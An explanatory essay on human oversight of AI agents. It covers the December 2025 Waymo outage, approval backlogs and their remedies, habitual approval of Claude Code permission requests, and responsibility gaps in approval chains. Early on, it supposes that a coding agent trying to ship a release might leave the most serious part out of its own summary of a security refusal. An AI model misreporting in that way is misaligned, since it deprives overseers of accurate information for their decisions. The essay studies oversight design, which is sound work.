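> The security reviewer refuses release 212 because the new login page lets visitors guess passwords without limit. It would accept a limit of five guesses, which the coding agent expects to add in two hours. The old version stays live until you answer. Two other releases are waiting for this one.

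Software should copy the refusal from the log word for word. The coding agent is trying to get the release out, so its own summary of the refusal might leave out the most serious part.

While they wait for a human to answer, the agents should release anything that others need. The coding agent can save its notes, release the checkout file and start another task, which is much easier than moving a car out of a blocked junction. The system also needs a safe default in case the human doesn't answer.

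### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's first account of the outage, explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

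The remote staff give a car advice but do not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that has requested confirmation stays where it is until somebody responds. In Coffman's terms, the car holds part of the road while it waits for permission to use the junction.

Two filings to the state regulator give the details: one from Waymo (2026), and one from the city, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

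| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
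| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Waymo says in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The blocked fire crew shows that the cars were already getting in the way before the surge in requests, but it doesn't disprove Waymo's claim, because the city's filing doesn't explain why the car blocking the crew had stopped.

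Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of those stops, and people retrieved it after the others. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but The Voice of San Francisco explains that some cars stopped more than once. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the number of stops doesn't measure the effect of the confirmation requests alone.

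The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its count is probably low, because staff put emergencies ahead of record-keeping. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move cars themselves, while the city documented at least four.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times to report blocked streets and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The mayor eventually phoned the chief executive. The mayor had also had to send a text during an emergency in June 2025, so the company had some warning that its hotline could fail.

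Waymo could have suspended its service sooner. It told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the power company had been too optimistic in estimating when the lights would return. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems right, since the cars did what their designers intended.

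### Why average load misleads

Suppose remote staff can handle 20 requests a minute and normally receive 12. A shared fault then raises the load to 60 a minute for ten minutes. The backlog grows by 40 a minute and reaches 400:

(60 − 20) × 10 = 400

When the load returns to 12 requests a minute, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 8 a minute, so clearing it takes another 50 minutes. If they answer requests in order, an agent that asks just as the fault ends waits 20 minutes. Over the hour, the 10-minute fault delays 1,200 requests by an average of 10 minutes each.

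One such fault a day raises the average load from 12 to 12.3 requests a minute. A manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the staff were idle for nearly 40% of the day.

The average rate of requests is a better guide to how many will arrive in any one minute when agents need help for unrelated reasons. If requests arrived independently at an average of 12 a minute, more than 20 would arrive in only about 1% of minutes, and a minute with 60 would practically never happen. But a power cut raises the same question for every car at once. Copies of one model may well ask for help at the same time even without an outside fault.

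The calculation also assumes that waiting agents don't cause more requests, but on a street they can. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. If each stopped car caused one further request every 50 minutes, 400 stopped cars would add 8 requests a minute. That would use up all the staff's spare capacity, so the queue would never clear.

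Answering the oldest request first may be a mistake, because the car that has waited longest could be fifth in a line and unable to move even with permission. Stanford CIS suggests that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A wait-for graph would show which car to free first.

### More staff, or fewer questions

This table compares four remedies for the same ten-minute fault, assuming that requests are proportional to the number of agents running and that the usual 12 requests a minute continue alongside 48 caused by the fault.

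| Remedy | Backlog after ten minutes | Time to clear it | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 200 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One decision for every six requests about the fault | 0 | None | None |
| Standing permission that covers half the requests about the fault | 160 | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Half the agents stop until the fault ends | 100 | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |

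Extra staff make it possible for a person to look at each case individually, but preventing any backlog would take three times the usual number of staff, who would be idle 80% of the time on a normal day. Calling people in when the trouble starts is cheaper but slower. If the second team arrives after ten minutes, the backlog has already reached 400, and the two teams need another 14 minutes to clear it.

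In March 2026, KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Waymo said it could add operators as demand rose, but would not tell the city how many it had added for emergencies.

Grouping requests works best in this example because most of them ask the same thing, but a wrong answer then applies to every agent in the group. If staff make mistakes in 1% of decisions, answering the 480 fault requests separately produces about five errors. A single answer for all 480 has a 99% chance of producing no errors and a 1% chance of producing 480. The requests may also be less alike than they seem. For example, a police officer might be directing traffic at one dark junction.

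Agents with standing permission don't have to ask a human, but the system loses a check. A confirmation requirement that causes little delay with 50 self-driving cars can stop a city's traffic with 800. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet.

Running fewer agents gets less work done, but it is the only one of these remedies that also takes obstacles off the road. It is most useful early, because stopping cars after a backlog has formed leaves the existing requests unanswered, and the cars still have to get off the street.

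Waymo's changes combine several of these remedies. The company now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals spike. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. SFCTA adds that Waymo described more training for hotline staff and a triage system for deciding which problems to handle first. The changes are sensible, but Waymo has not published figures showing how much they reduce waiting times or whether they lead cars to make more mistakes at dark signals.

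### Stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis stalled again, but for different reasons, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. One passenger saw a message that help would arrive within five minutes, The Republic reports, but nobody came. Staff who can only give advice may be of little use if the cars cannot drive.

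On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some needed towing. Many people nearby reported losing mobile phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman explains that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once even with working communications. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, so it is unclear how much the phone network contributed. Still, an agent that depends on remote approval needs a safe action it can take without a connection.

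Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again on 18 November, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The Machine Record, a registry of incidents, reports in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) that the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. The smaller fleet probably meant that fewer cars got stuck, but there is no comparison with a full fleet in the same storm.

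None of these events repeated the conditions of December 2025, so they don't show whether the changes for dark signals work. A police officer in the road can tell a stalled car what to do within seconds, but this only helps if the car understands the instructions. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November for a software update, partly because of problems at junctions that people were controlling by hand.

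### Approving by habit

A person who answers quickly may not be reading the requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of the tool's permission requests. Those users may have been approving by habit, but it may also be that most of the requests deserved approval.

Another Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some people may therefore switch from checking each step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. Watching for trouble works less well for actions that take effect before anyone can interrupt.

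A long queue makes careless approval more tempting. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 requests in the hour after the fault begins are harmful. Staff who catch 80% of these let two or three through. If they skim to clear the backlog and catch only 30%, they let about eight through. The shorter queue would look like an improvement unless somebody checked the decisions.

The approval rate can't distinguish careful staff from careless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who never reads them approves 100%. A better test is to slip in some requests known to be harmful, which are blocked from taking effect, and count how many the staff refuse.

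A designer might reasonably give agents standing permission for an action that people have approved 1,000 times in a row, but someone should first review a sample of those approvals carefully. If people approved the action out of habit, their approvals are weak evidence that it is safe.

### Who is responsible for a stall

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, show when a group can reach a decision for which no member is responsible. They count a member as responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, that member could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. If no member meets this test, the outcome is a responsibility gap.

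To launch American nuclear missiles, for example, the president must give the order, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the missiles don't launch, nobody is responsible in this sense, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone.

Chains of approval in the shop have the same gap. Suppose a release needs approval from the reviewer and then from the release agent:

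| What happens | Who could have guaranteed the opposite? |
|---|---|
| Both approve and the release goes out | Either of them |
| The reviewer approves and the release agent refuses | The release agent |
| The reviewer refuses | Nobody |

In the last case, the reviewer could not have guaranteed a release by approving it, because the release agent might still have refused.

For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, Naumov and Tao prove that there are no gaps if and only if every possible path includes a point where one person can force either outcome. They call this an elected dictatorship. That person can differ from path to path.

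If every refusal goes to the owner, who can then approve or refuse the release, the owner is responsible for those decisions. But this creates a new gap in responsibility when both agents approve. The owner never sees the release, and neither agent could have guaranteed that it would stop, since a refusal would only have sent it to the owner, who might have approved it. To close this gap as well, the owner needs the power to stop any release before it goes out, including those both agents approve.

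A serious drawback is that an owner who can force either outcome can also override the reviewer's protective veto. The shop could reduce this danger by having the person in charge of security decide whether security refusals stand, so that nobody whose main concern is speed can overrule them.

An arbiter also needs information. Naumov and Tao give the example of drawing straws, where Bob's choice decides the outcome. He doesn't know which straw is short, so it would be odd to hold him responsible for drawing it. They prove that, when information is incomplete, there is no responsibility gap if every path includes someone who *knows* how to force either outcome, although some other arrangements also avoid gaps. An owner who sees only "Approve release 212?" is in much the same position as Bob, with the power to decide but too little information.

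The theorem covers only two outcomes, but the owner may be able to approve a release, refuse it or send it back for changes. With three outcomes, a group can avoid gaps even if nobody can force a particular result. Naming an arbiter who can force any of the three is still a simple way to close the gap. But an arbiter can't force anything if nobody can reach them, so the shop should also name a deputy with the same power.
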